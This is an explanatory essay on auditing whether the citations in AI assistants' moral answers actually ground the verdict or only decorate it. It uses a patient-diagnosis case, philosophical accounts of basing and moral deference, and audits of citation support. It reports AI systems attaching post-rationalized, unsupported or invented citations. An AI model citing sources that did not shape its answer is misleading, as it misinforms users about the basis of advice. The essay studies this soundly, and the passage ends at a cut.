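# Retrieved citations in AI moral reasoning: testing whether they ground the answer or decorate it

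## What a citation in a moral answer can mean

Many AI assistants search for documents before they answer a question and link parts of the answer to what they found. On a question about a date or a name, the links let people check the answer. When people ask a moral question, a link may lead to an ethics code, a philosopher's article or a psychological study. Such a citation can identify a source the answer depends on. It can also be decoration, adding credibility to a conclusion the model would have reached without any documents.

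Suppose a family asks a doctor not to tell a patient her diagnosis because they fear she will lose hope. The doctor asks an AI assistant what to do, and it answers "she should be told" and cites a professional code. *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, supports that answer. It calls withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent "ethically unacceptable", except in an emergency in which the patient cannot make an informed decision. A doctor who follows the link will find a real text that agrees with the answer, but will not learn whether that text influenced the assistant's answer.

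### How retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the name to work at Facebook in 2020. They write ordinary generation as a function, y = f(x), where x is the question and y is the answer. With retrieval, a search component takes the question and returns documents z, and the answer becomes f(x, z). In the simplest arrangement, software joins the documents to the question and the model processes them as one text.

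Google's documentation describes how its Gemini models search the web and cite pages. The model first assesses whether a web search could improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more search queries, processes the results and composes a reply. The system returns the reply with a record that links stretches of text, by character position, to web pages. In Google's example, about the winner of the 2024 European football championship, the first sentence links to one page and the second to two.

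Two of these steps happen before the model has seen any sources. In the diagnosis case, a model that leans towards disclosure may search for "physician duty to disclose diagnosis" and get pages about that duty. A search for "family request for nondisclosure" would probably return pages with more divided views. The trained-in view, meaning the verdict a model gives from its training alone, can therefore shape the evidence as well as the answer.

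Retrieving documents also does not guarantee that they affect the answer. If f(x, z) is the model's answer to question x given documents z, it may be "she should be told" for every z. Google calls any reply composed from search results "grounded". An auditor needs a stricter definition, under which a source grounds an answer only if its content changes the verdict, the reasons or the limits placed on them, or if the answer depends on it in some other testable way.

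### Three ways of attaching a citation

How much a citation can reveal depends partly on when the system adds it to the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes the common designs.

**A citation can be added after the answer is written.** The model writes "she should be told" from memory, and the system then looks for a document that supports the sentence, so the document cannot have influenced the answer.

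In the **retrieve, answer, then match** method, the model uses retrieved documents to write an answer without citations, and a later step finds support for each sentence. In the version that Wallat and colleagues describe, the later step is a new, independent search, so it can cite a document the model never had. Commercial versions may match against the supplied documents instead. Cohere's *RAG Citations*, a guide for developers, describes a default "accurate" mode in which the model completes its answer and then maps citations onto it. "Accurate" here refers to how well each citation lines up with the words of the finished text. LangChain's *How to get a RAG application to add citations* lists a similar method, in which a second model call annotates a finished answer, as the last of five options.

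**A model can write the answer and its citations together**, as it does with Anthropic's *Citations* feature. Software splits the documents into sentences, the model includes references to them in its reply, and the software turns those references into quoted passages. Anthropic guarantees that each reference is a valid pointer to a supplied document, which rules out invented sources. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the passage supports the claim or whether the model used it.

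Wallat and colleagues call citations from the two after-the-fact designs "unfaithful to the model by design". For matching, that is slightly too strong, because the documents were in view, one of them may well have influenced the answer, and the matching step may happen to pick that one. But the step compares a finished sentence with a set of texts, and it would pick the same text if the model had ignored all of them. So the citation is no evidence of what produced the answer, even when it identifies the right document. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes other after-the-fact methods that trace sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns. These at least examine the process that produced the text, but they require more computation.

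Writing citations inline removes the problem of timing. Cohere's guide says that citations in its inline "fast" mode appear at the moment the model uses a piece of outside context, but van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, give a reason to doubt that inline citations show use. They ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on short factual questions such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

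The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the places that affected the citation. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet swapping the activation at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation seems to have recorded that the same name appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation can come from a shallow matching process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they partly inferred that the two processes are separate. The model was also small and the questions simple, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this happens in moral answers. It does show that a citation's position within the text is weak evidence that the answer relies on the source. Moral answers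 also contain many words that such a process could match, such as "patients", "disclosure" and "autonomy".

Advice to developers can point the other way. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared inline citing with citing afterwards on four datasets of factual and scientific material, and they recommend citing afterwards as the default for high-stakes uses. On one question-answering set, the more elaborate after-the-fact method covered 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its inline counterpart, and also scored higher on correctness (42% against 21%). On a fact-checking set, inline citing was far more correct (94% against 75%) but covered much less (27% against 74%). These measures suit anyone who wants answers that are easy to check, but none of them tests whether a source influenced the answer. A hospital could therefore follow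 the recommendation and get better-supported replies while knowing less about where those replies came from.

### Correctness and faithfulness

Most evaluations measure citation correctness, meaning whether the cited document supports the sentence it is attached to. Researchers often automate this check with a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Van Dort and Heuss point out that such methods test whether a source could support a claim, not whether it caused the claim.

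For the causal question, Wallat and colleagues define citation faithfulness. A citation is faithful when it meets all of these conditions:

- the document is among those the model retrieved;
- the document supports the claim that the statement expresses;
- the document had a causal effect on that claim.

Correctness is the middle condition, so a faithful citation is always correct, while a correct one may be unfaithful.

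Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin" and cites two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising its nightlife. The nightlife citation is incorrect because the document shares only a word with the answer. The other citation is correct, but the model may have either taken the answer from that document or already learned it in training and then cited a document that agreed. They call this second case post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

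Wallat and colleagues also describe how a document can influence an answer without supporting it. A document about Bonn no longer being Germany's capital might help a model answer "Berlin", even though the document does not contain that answer.

The same possibilities exist in the diagnosis case, because the code contains more than its main rule. The AMA's guidelines also advise physicians to consult the family, colleagues or an ethics committee about the benefits and harms of delaying disclosure, to follow a definite plan so the delay does not become permanent, and to disclose medical errors.

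| Relation of the cited text to the answer | "Berlin" | "She should be told" |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it and helped cause it | The model took the answer from the document | The rule against withholding moved the assistant to this verdict |
| Supports it, did not help cause it | Training supplied the answer; the document agrees | The assistant would have given this verdict anyway; the rule agrees |
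| Helped cause it, does not support it | The note that Bonn is no longer the capital | The advice to consult the family, which shaped the reply but does not require telling her |
| Neither | The night-life document | The line on medical errors, which shares the idea of disclosure |

One answer can fall into several rows at once. Suppose the assistant would have said "she should be told" without the code, but took the exception for emergencies and the need for a definite plan from it. The citation is then faithful for the sentences about exceptions and planning, but post-rationalized for the verdict. Faithfulness is a property of one claim paired with one document, so a single score for the whole answer hides these differences.

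It also matters which claim the words express. In their 2024 preprint, Wallat and colleagues applied the conditions on support and causation to the statement, meaning the text that carries the citation. The published version applies them to the underlying claim. In the "Berlin" example, the claim is easy to identify from the statement. "She should be told" is more ambiguous. It could express the general claim that physicians may not keep diagnoses from patients without their consent, which the code supports. It could also mean that this woman should hear her diagnosis now, whatever she prefers. The code does not support that claim, because under its guidelines physicians should fit disclosure to the patient's preferences and let her decide whether to receive the information. It therefore matters whether she has said she would rather not know or has not been asked.

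The causal condition is the hardest to apply. Wallat and colleagues concede that it is abstract and offer two signs of a faithful citation. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the statement, or at least the process behind it. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, which they tested by planting words from the model's answers in unrelated documents. The first sign is hard to check because the process can change while the statement stays the same. If someone deletes the sentence about Berlin, the model may answer "Berlin" again from memory, so the unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the document the first time. Van Dort and Heuss infer that an auditor must look inside the model. They are right that the text of a single answer cannot reveal its cause. But comparing many answers under controlled changes to the documents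 still provides ordinary causal evidence, and for most commercial systems it is the only kind an outsider can get. This evidence is weakest where the model's memory and the document agree.

### What changes when the question is moral

The experiments above concern capitals, films and penguins. Moral questions differ partly because they have no agreed answer key, which affects what any test can establish. A researcher studying factual answers can choose questions that a model gets wrong from memory, supply the right document and see whether the error disappears. Questions about events later than the training data work even better, because a correct answer almost has to come from the search. On the diagnosis question, a changed verdict shows that a document had influence, but not that the answer improved, and an unchanged verdict doesn't indicate an error. The closest equivalent to a recent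 event is a local rule. If the hospital has an unpublished written procedure for family requests, the model cannot have learned its contents in training.

Respectable sources also support both sides. The AMA's opinion describes a conflict between the physician's duties to promote the patient's welfare and to respect her autonomy, and the profession has not always resolved it in the same way. Withholding information on medical grounds is traditionally called "therapeutic privilege", a term the AMA (2011) still used in an earlier wording of the opinion. *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story* (O'Reilly, 2006) reported the policy that made the practice unacceptable. A search that found older medical ethics, or present-day defences of family-led decisions, could have supplied a correct citation for withholding information.

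This weakens correctness as a safeguard. Hardly any reliable document names Bonn as today's capital, so requiring a supporting source screens out the wrong answer. In the diagnosis case, the requirement screens out very little, because a competent search can find support for either verdict. Some pipelines also filter out contradictory information, which Cheng and colleagues describe as part of "denoising" in the generation step. Filtering is reasonable for an outdated page about Bonn, but in medical ethics it could remove serious dissent and leave the doctor with sources that appear unanimous.

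Finally, models have strong trained-in views on moral questions. Developers train them on text that often discusses truth-telling in medicine, and also train them to respond to ethical questions in particular ways. A model therefore probably has a verdict on the diagnosis case before it receives any document, which is all that post-rationalization requires. Whether moral citations are unfaithful more often than factual ones has to be measured, because a good document may change a verdict that weighs several considerations more easily than it changes a factual answer like "Berlin".

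The AMA's code may have been in the assistant's training data. If so, it could have helped form the assistant's view months before the doctor asked, while the copy retrieved that day changed nothing. The code would then have influenced the verdict, but the citation would still fail the faithfulness test, which concerns the effect of the retrieved copy.

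## Deciding beforehand what would count as grounding

An auditor can rerun the diagnosis question without the AMA's code and compare the answers. If both conclude "she should be told", the code made no visible difference to the verdict, but it may have changed the reasons, for example from honesty to the patient's autonomy. It may also have added an exception, such as the one for emergencies, or changed the model's confidence. A model that recommended disclosure in 70 out of 100 runs and called the choice finely balanced might recommend it in 95 when given the code, and stop calling the choice finely balanced.

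A test that records only verdicts misses most of this. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize benchmarks of moral ability, which usually check whether a model picks the right action but not how it got there. They argue that a model with a correct answer and bad reasons is unreliable in new or ambiguous situations. Exceptions matter too, because a doctor whose patient is unconscious needs the emergency clause more than the general rule.

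The auditor has to choose among these effects before running the test. Language models word their answers differently from one run to the next, so two answers will nearly always differ in their reasons, exceptions or hedges. An auditor can then cite those differences as evidence of grounding, or an unchanged verdict as evidence of decoration, depending on which they hope to find. Writing down the claim and the size of change that would count before the test prevents this.

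### When the source agrees with the model

Suppose a model recommends disclosure in 97 of 100 runs without the code and in 98 with it. The code could have added three points at most, so the comparison had almost no chance of showing an effect on the verdict. The model may have ignored the code, or it may have relied on it while its training also supported the same verdict. People are often in this position. A doctor who has always thought that patients should be told, and who then reads the code and finds its reasoning good, can cite it honestly even though she would keep her view if the AMA withdrew the opinion.

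Philosophers call the link between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. Two examples in *Epistemic Reasons II* illustrate why this link is more than causation. Bobby expects to see an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie, which is a poor reason but still his reason. Jessie has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head, but the lesion isn't her reason for holding any of them. Accounts of basing describe human beliefs, but an auditor can apply them to models by substituting "verdict" for "belief" and "retrieved text" for "reason", without deciding whether models have beliefs.

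The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets out the main rival accounts of what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On a causal account, the reason must produce or sustain the belief, so removing a source should change a verdict that depends on it. But a verdict can have more than one sufficient support. The encyclopedia gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the centre leg would be enough to hold it up. The table would stay up without the centre leg. Similarly, a belief with two sufficient causes rests on both, even though removing one would not change it.

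Kevin McCain's 2012 causal account allows for such cases. Roughly, a reason causes a belief if changing the reason would change the belief, leaving aside any redundant causes. A person's reasons must also be enough, together, to sustain the belief if every other direct cause were removed. Testing this in the diagnosis case would mean removing the model's trained-in view and seeing whether the code alone produces the verdict, which an outside auditor can't do. The nearest substitute is to test the model on a question where it has no settled view, or with an unpublished local rule. If codes decide the verdict there, the model can base a verdict on a code, but an auditor would still be inferring that it did so in the diagnosis case.

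A removal test can also mislead when the verdict does change. Alvin Plantinga imagines seeing Sylvia, getting rattled, dropping a cup of tea and scalding his leg. His belief that he sees her helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but isn't evidence for it. Similarly, any long professional document might push a model towards formal, cautious advice. Removing the code would then change the verdict even though the code's content had not influenced it. To rule this out, the auditor also needs to replace the code with an unrelated document of similar length and tone and compare the verdicts.

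Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer raises a different difficulty. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer consults a deck of cards, trusts them completely and concludes that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The wish to see a single culprit is so strong that the argument alone could not have convinced the lawyer. Lehrer held that the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found that unconvincing, because the cards alone produced the belief. A model that got its verdict from training and then retrieves a good argument for it may be in the same position.

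Marshall Swain sided with Lehrer and offered a counterfactual account in which, very roughly, a reason grounds a belief if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been missing. By that standard, a model that follows codes whenever it has no answer of its own might pass on the diagnosis question too, even if the code had no effect on this answer. It would still fail the faithfulness definition of Wallat and colleagues, which requires an actual effect.

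Joseph Tolliver objected that Swain's account can get the direction of support wrong. Suppose a student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period. If she had lacked the measurement but kept her belief about the period, that belief could have supported her belief about the length. But her belief about the length isn't based on the one about the period. Retrieval can reverse the direction of support in the same way, when a model's leaning towards a verdict shapes the search and the search then finds a code that could have supported the verdict by itself.

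Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. This account is the closest to a removal test, but it appears to exclude the doctor with two good reasons, which is a strong argument against using a removal test to define grounding.

On doxastic accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the person takes that reason to be a good one. By this test, a citation is almost enough to show grounding, since a model that writes "because the code forbids withholding" has presented the code as a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Ezekiel, whose cult leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but that doesn't make his belief in God the basis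 of his other beliefs. Training a model to attach sources to all its answers could likewise lead it to present them as good reasons even when its answers aren't based on them.

Keith Korcz's mixed account deals with Ezekiel by requiring that the endorsement itself arise from the reason and the belief it concerns. An auditor can test something close to that by editing the code to permit withholding and asking the model again. The model may well keep its verdict, because training supports that verdict, but it should stop citing the code in support or report that the code disagrees. If it still cites the edited code as support, the citation doesn't depend on what the code contains and is decoration. When the original source agrees with the model, passing this test doesn't establish grounding, because a shallow matching process of the kind van Dort and Heuss describe might also drop the citation.

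### Whether a moral verdict ought to move

A verdict that follows its source is often a good result on questions of fact, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with adopting a moral view because an authority holds it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers any moral question. Relying on it seems problematic to him in a way that relying on a map app does not. He defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis that someone believes it. A person who takes advice, sees the reason behind it and then believes for that reason has not deferred.

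There are several arguments against moral deference. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) focuses on "pure" testimony, a moral claim given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Hills reports Robert Hopkins's suggestion that people need a right to a moral belief, which they have only if they are aware of the reasons that make it true. Testimony might then pass on knowledge that the hearer has no right to use.

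Hills argues that moral understanding is what matters. It is a set of abilities that includes being able to explain in one's own words why a claim is true and to draw the right conclusion in similar cases. Hearing only a verdict doesn't give someone those abilities, much as hearing an explanation of swimming doesn't teach anyone to swim. She adds that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth.

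*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath, 2011) argues that moral deference poses a serious puzzle for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist and some are not obvious, then some people should be better placed to find them, and deferring to those people should seem as ordinary as deferring to someone about geography, but it doesn't.

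Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people constantly rely on moral testimony but call it advice. In one of her cases, a journalist about to leave for a conflict zone can't decide whether evading her family's questions would amount to lying, so she asks a friend whose judgment she trusts. That seems sensible, because the friend may be less biased or more practised at telling evasion from lying, and with further reflection the journalist could talk herself out of good advice. Sliwa argues that when relying on moral testimony seems disturbing, the person has some other fault. A man who has to phone a friend before ruining his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer, but since he doesn't, he should ask.

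Enoch (2014), in *Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required. The critics concede part of this. Hills accepts that people with poor or biased moral judgment may do better to follow someone else's. Howell doubts that the act of deferring is usually at fault and locates the problem in the person who needs to defer. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects all the major explanations of what is wrong with deference but defends a moderate objection of her own. The moderate position, that deference is second best but sometimes still the right choice, seems the most defensible.

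Sliwa's treatment of controversy applies to software, though much of this debate concerns people's character and does not. In her example, Eleanor becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Other equally reliable friends would have told her the opposite, so one friend's word is a poor guide on that question. The same problem arises when respectable documents disagree and a retrieval system happens to return one of them. A model whose verdict follows whichever page ranks first depends heavily on its sources, and this dependence makes its advice worse.

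A verdict that stays the same isn't necessarily a failure either. Sliwa also imagines a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. Even reliable testimony is one piece of evidence among others, and the patient should weigh it against what she already knows. A model that still answers "she should be told" after retrieving one contrary opinion may have ignored the opinion or given it about the weight it deserved. We can't tell which from the verdict alone, but an answer that sets out the objection and responds to it is some evidence that the model gave the opinion due weight.

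### Sources that settle a question and sources that argue

How much a source should change the model's verdict depends on what the source contributes. If the doctor asks what the AMA's code requires, the answer should follow the text of the code, even when the text conflicts with the view the model learned in training. The institution's name is essential, because another association's code would answer a different question. The same holds for a statute or a hospital's written procedure. If someone reverses the relevant clause and the answer doesn't change, the answer is wrong. The objections to moral deference don't apply here, because the model is reporting a rule without judging whether the rule is good.

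Much the same is true of facts, such as a study's findings on how patients fared after families kept a diagnosis from them. Howell calls relying on experts for such facts "empirical" moral deference and finds it unproblematic, even though the conclusion is moral. He is more troubled by "derivative" deference, in which someone asks a priest to weigh values the two already share, and most troubled by "foundational" deference, in which the person adopts a new value because the priest holds it. An AI could defer to a retrieved document in any of these ways. Changing a verdict after reading new facts is therefore much easier to defend than changing it after reading a bare statement that families have the right to decide.

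How far an argument changes a verdict should depend on its quality and not on who wrote it, and experiments can check this by swapping the name attached to a text. Hills's account of understanding suggests a further test, since someone who has grasped why a claim is true can handle a case that is similar but not identical. Suppose the retrieved article contains an argument for disclosure based on the patient's right to make her own decisions. The auditor can then ask about a patient who has clearly said that she does not want to know. A model that has taken up the argument should move towards respecting her wish, while one that has copied the conclusion would still recommend disclosure. The auditor must also ask this second question without the article, because the argument will have been in many models' training data.

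The doctor's question of what to do is partly about the rules of the profession and partly about what is right in this family. An audit should score the two parts separately, or a model that reports those rules accurately will get credit for moral reasoning it did not do.

Galatolo and colleagues favour systems that help people deliberate over systems that make moral judgments for them. The systems they favour must be able to justify a verdict as well as reach one. On that view, a source that gives the doctor a good reason is useful even if it doesn't change the verdict.

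### How much influence human citations carry

Human citations also vary in how much influence they reflect. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked researchers how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their 2015 papers, which cited work in 15 fields from oncology to linguistics. They received answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 citations. Excluding self-citations, 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence, such as adding a sentence or two to the discussion. Only 17.6% had a major influence, such as supplying the theory or method or motivating the project.

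A reference that led a scholar to add a sentence helped cause that sentence, and would pass a faithfulness test for it. Scholars also cite to give context or to criticise. These figures therefore do not show that half of scholarly citations are decorative. The survey asked about research choices, not individual claims, so its 53.6% cannot be compared with Khan and Bhuyan's estimate for AI citations. It does suggest that an auditor who requires every cited source to change the conclusion is setting a standard that scholars do not meet.

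The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose from 6.2% for a paper with a single citation to 20.6% for one with 10,000, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a famous source is decorative, at least when people do the citing. These estimates rely on self-reports from the 15% of invited authors who finished the survey. To check for one bias, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some respondents how often others had cited a reference, and this did not measurably change the influence they reported. The check can't detect respondents who are sincerely wrong about what influenced them, which is a particular concern for moral reasoning because people often supply their reasons after they have made up their minds.

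Evidence from clinical ethics is more limited but closer to the diagnosis case. Under US professional standards, hospital ethics consultants should give recommendations that align with scholarly literature, professional statements, law and policy. For *On What Grounds?*, Turner, Brummett and Salter (2025) asked consultants and educators which references they use. Ninety-five people named 451 references, of which 315 were unique. The references ranged from case law and hospital policies to official religious teachings. The lists overlapped very little, even on the same topics.

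This was a pilot study with a convenience sample from two email lists, and it leaves open whether people with different references also give different recommendations. Still, it offers no standard reading list for judging a model's citations. If an auditor swaps one respectable source for another and gets the same verdict, that does not show the model is doing something careful consultants avoid, because they may well reach the same recommendation from different texts.

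### Claims and what would refute them

Most of the claims below need a control run, which uses the same question without the change being tested. "As often" means within a margin that the auditor fixed in advance, over enough runs to detect a larger difference. With only ten runs with the change and ten without, an unchanged verdict is only weak evidence against a claim.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
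|---|---|
| The source informed the verdict, in the sense of tipping it | The verdict comes out as often without the source, or with an unrelated document in its place |
| The answer rests on a source that the model already agreed with | After an edit reverses the source's position, the model still cites it in support |
| The source supplied the reasons | The same reasons appear as often without it |
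| The source supplied an exception | The exception appears as often after the auditor deletes the passage that states it |
| The source raised the confidence | Without the source, repeated runs agree with one another as often and hedge no more |
| The answer reports what a rule requires | The answer stays the same after the rule's text changes on that point |
| The model took up the source's argument | The source shifts the verdict in the original case but not in similar cases that the argument also covers |

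## Checking that the source exists and supports the sentence

This check doesn't require running the model again, so it takes the fewest resources and comes first. A citation fails the faithfulness test if the page is missing or the text doesn't support the sentence, regardless of what produced the sentence. The auditor splits the answer into claims, opens each cited source, judges whether it supports the claim, and counts the results.

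Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because a source may support only part of it. "She should be told, except in an emergency" contains two claims. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so "it" might be replaced with "the AMA's code". In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a language model to extract claims from the summaries that Google places above its search results. In a hand-checked sample, only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts. An auditor who automates this step should reread the answer for omissions. In a moral answer, words such as "may", "must" and "usually" also have to stay with the claims they modify.

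When a link doesn't open, the page may have disappeared or may never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up failed links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy. This method can mislabel a real page that the archive never saved. Some live pages also block automated visitors, so a person should try the link in a browser before rejecting it.

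Rao and colleagues tested ten models and research agents and classed 3–13% of their links as invented. On a separate set of expert-written questions, the share of links that failed for any reason ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates of invention, 1–2%, in conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and in tests of the same companies' models. Links to real pages that don't support the claim are a much larger problem.

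### Precision and recall

Two fractions summarise the result:

- **Citation precision** = citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations
- **Citation recall** = claims that their cited sources support ÷ all claims that need a citation

Suppose the assistant gives the doctor this four-sentence answer.

| Sentence | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| She should be told her diagnosis. | None | No source given |
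| The AMA's code calls withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent ethically unacceptable. | AMA code | Yes |
| The code makes an exception for emergencies in which the patient cannot make an informed decision. | AMA code | Yes |
| The code requires the doctor to get the family's agreement first. | AMA code | No; it advises consulting the family, among others, about delay |

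Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. If all four sentences need a citation, recall is 2/4, or 50%. Deleting the citation from the last sentence would raise precision to 100% but leave the false statement in place. Recall would stay at 50%, so an auditor should report both.

Recall also depends on whether a verdict counts as a sentence that needs a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a language model to decide which sentences need one. The model's instructions list concrete factual claims, empirical results, numbers, comparisons and attributions. "She should be told" is none of these, so a model following the instructions would probably leave it out, and recall would rise to 67%. The most important sentence in the answer would then have no effect on the score. An auditor of moral answers should decide in advance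 whether verdicts need citations, and report the verdict's support separately.

### Letting software judge support

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so most studies automate it. An entailment classifier, which judges whether one text implies another, can miss support that is paraphrased or spread over several passages. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues used such a classifier to audit Google's summaries on health questions. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support and the classifier did not. After correcting for these errors, Agnoli and colleagues raised their estimate of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%.

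The alternative is to have a second language model judge whether the source supports the claim. Such a judge can handle paraphrase and finer categories, but the standard it applies depends on the wording of its instructions. Under *DEEPRUBRIC*'s instructions for precision, a source counts if it supports "some key points" of the statement. The false sentence about the family's agreement might pass, because the code does mention consulting the family.

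The judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the source it receives. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), the judge of topical relevance received at most 5,000 characters of each page, which in a philosophy article may not extend past the introduction. Paywalls can also keep the text from the judge. Rao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which software detected miscitations almost perfectly when it could open the paper, but with only 66–80% accuracy when it could not.

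Agreement between model judges and people varies widely. The judge that Xu and colleagues used matched the human label on 98 of 100 claims and was too generous on the other two. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports exact agreement on 76% of sentences in a harder task with six labels. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.62 between its judge and human annotators. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard*, also doubt that a model judge is reliable by itself. They let theirs search, and its accuracy at picking the paper a human author had cited was 68.1%, close to the 69.2% that people achieve. This task differs from judging support, because several papers may support the same sentence.

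None of these checks tested the judges on moral claims. An auditor should therefore hand-grade a sample of moral answers before trusting a judge, and report whether the judge tends to be too strict or too lenient.

### What recent audits found

The studies below measured citation support on factual, research and health questions, except for some public debate questions in the DeepTRACE set. They counted different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other.

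| Study | Systems and questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Nine public search and research tools; 303 debate and expert questions, August 2025 | Citations that support their sentence | 31–79% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models acting as research agents | Claims whose facts the cited page supports | 39–77% |
| Xu and colleagues | Google's summaries for trending searches; 98,020 claims | Claims that the cited pages, taken together, support | 89% |
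| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source research agents; 20 research tasks | Citation recall | 59%, 29% and 7% |
| Amani and colleagues | Four companies' assistants; donated conversations and controlled tests | Claims supported by the citation directly after them | 30–46% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google's summaries for 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | Cited statements that a cited page supports | 57%, corrected |

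Two of these studies audited the same Google product. Xu and colleagues found a support rate of 89%, but they accepted support from any page cited in the summary, and their searches were mostly about sport and entertainment. Agnoli and colleagues found a rate of 57% when they checked each statement against its own citations, using longer, more conversational questions. A doctor's question about a patient is more like those questions, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

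A working link to a page on the right topic is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. For the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported a far smaller share of claims. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout.

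Precision can also be high while recall is poor. In a further run on 50 tasks, the best of the three agents that Hirsch and colleagues tested had a precision of 88% but a recall of only 65%.

Failing this check doesn't prove that the model didn't use its sources. Amani and colleagues found that for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only in pages the system had retrieved but never cited. Those claims may have come from the uncited pages or from the model's training. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through their agents step by step and found that in the best agent, about 70% of the errors in final reports were citation mistakes, such as a missing or incomplete citation. The rest were claims with no adequate basis in the material the agent had received. An auditor who finds an unsupported sentence should therefore search the other retrieved documents before calling it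 invented.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

Saxena and colleagues compared the two methods and describe a consistent trade-off in which citing afterwards covers more of the expected sources, while citing inline is more often correct. Their figures show this clearly on only one of the four datasets, the fact-checking set FEVER, where the most elaborate inline method was far more correct but covered much less. On the question-answering set ALCE, citing afterwards scored higher on both measures. On a set with long documents, both methods scored 12% on correctness, and citing afterwards had more coverage (78% against 65%). On scientific papers, the two were almost equal on both measures.

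Even on FEVER, the trade-off was much smaller with plain retrieval and no extra reasoning steps. In that setup, inline citing scored 77% on correctness and 70% on coverage, against 67% and 75% for citing afterwards. Retrieval made a larger difference, since inline citing scored only 27% on correctness without it. Human graders found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with inline citations.

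Saxena and colleagues scored "correctness" by comparing each system's citations with a reference list and combining precision and recall, so a sound source that isn't on the list counts as an error. This works for FEVER, where annotators have recorded the evidence for each claim. But the clinical ethics consultants surveyed by Turner, Brummett and Salter had so few references in common that no comparable list exists for the diagnosis case. All but one of the methods also ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for moral answers, and an auditor would do better to judge directly whether each source supports its sentence.

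### How moral sources get misread

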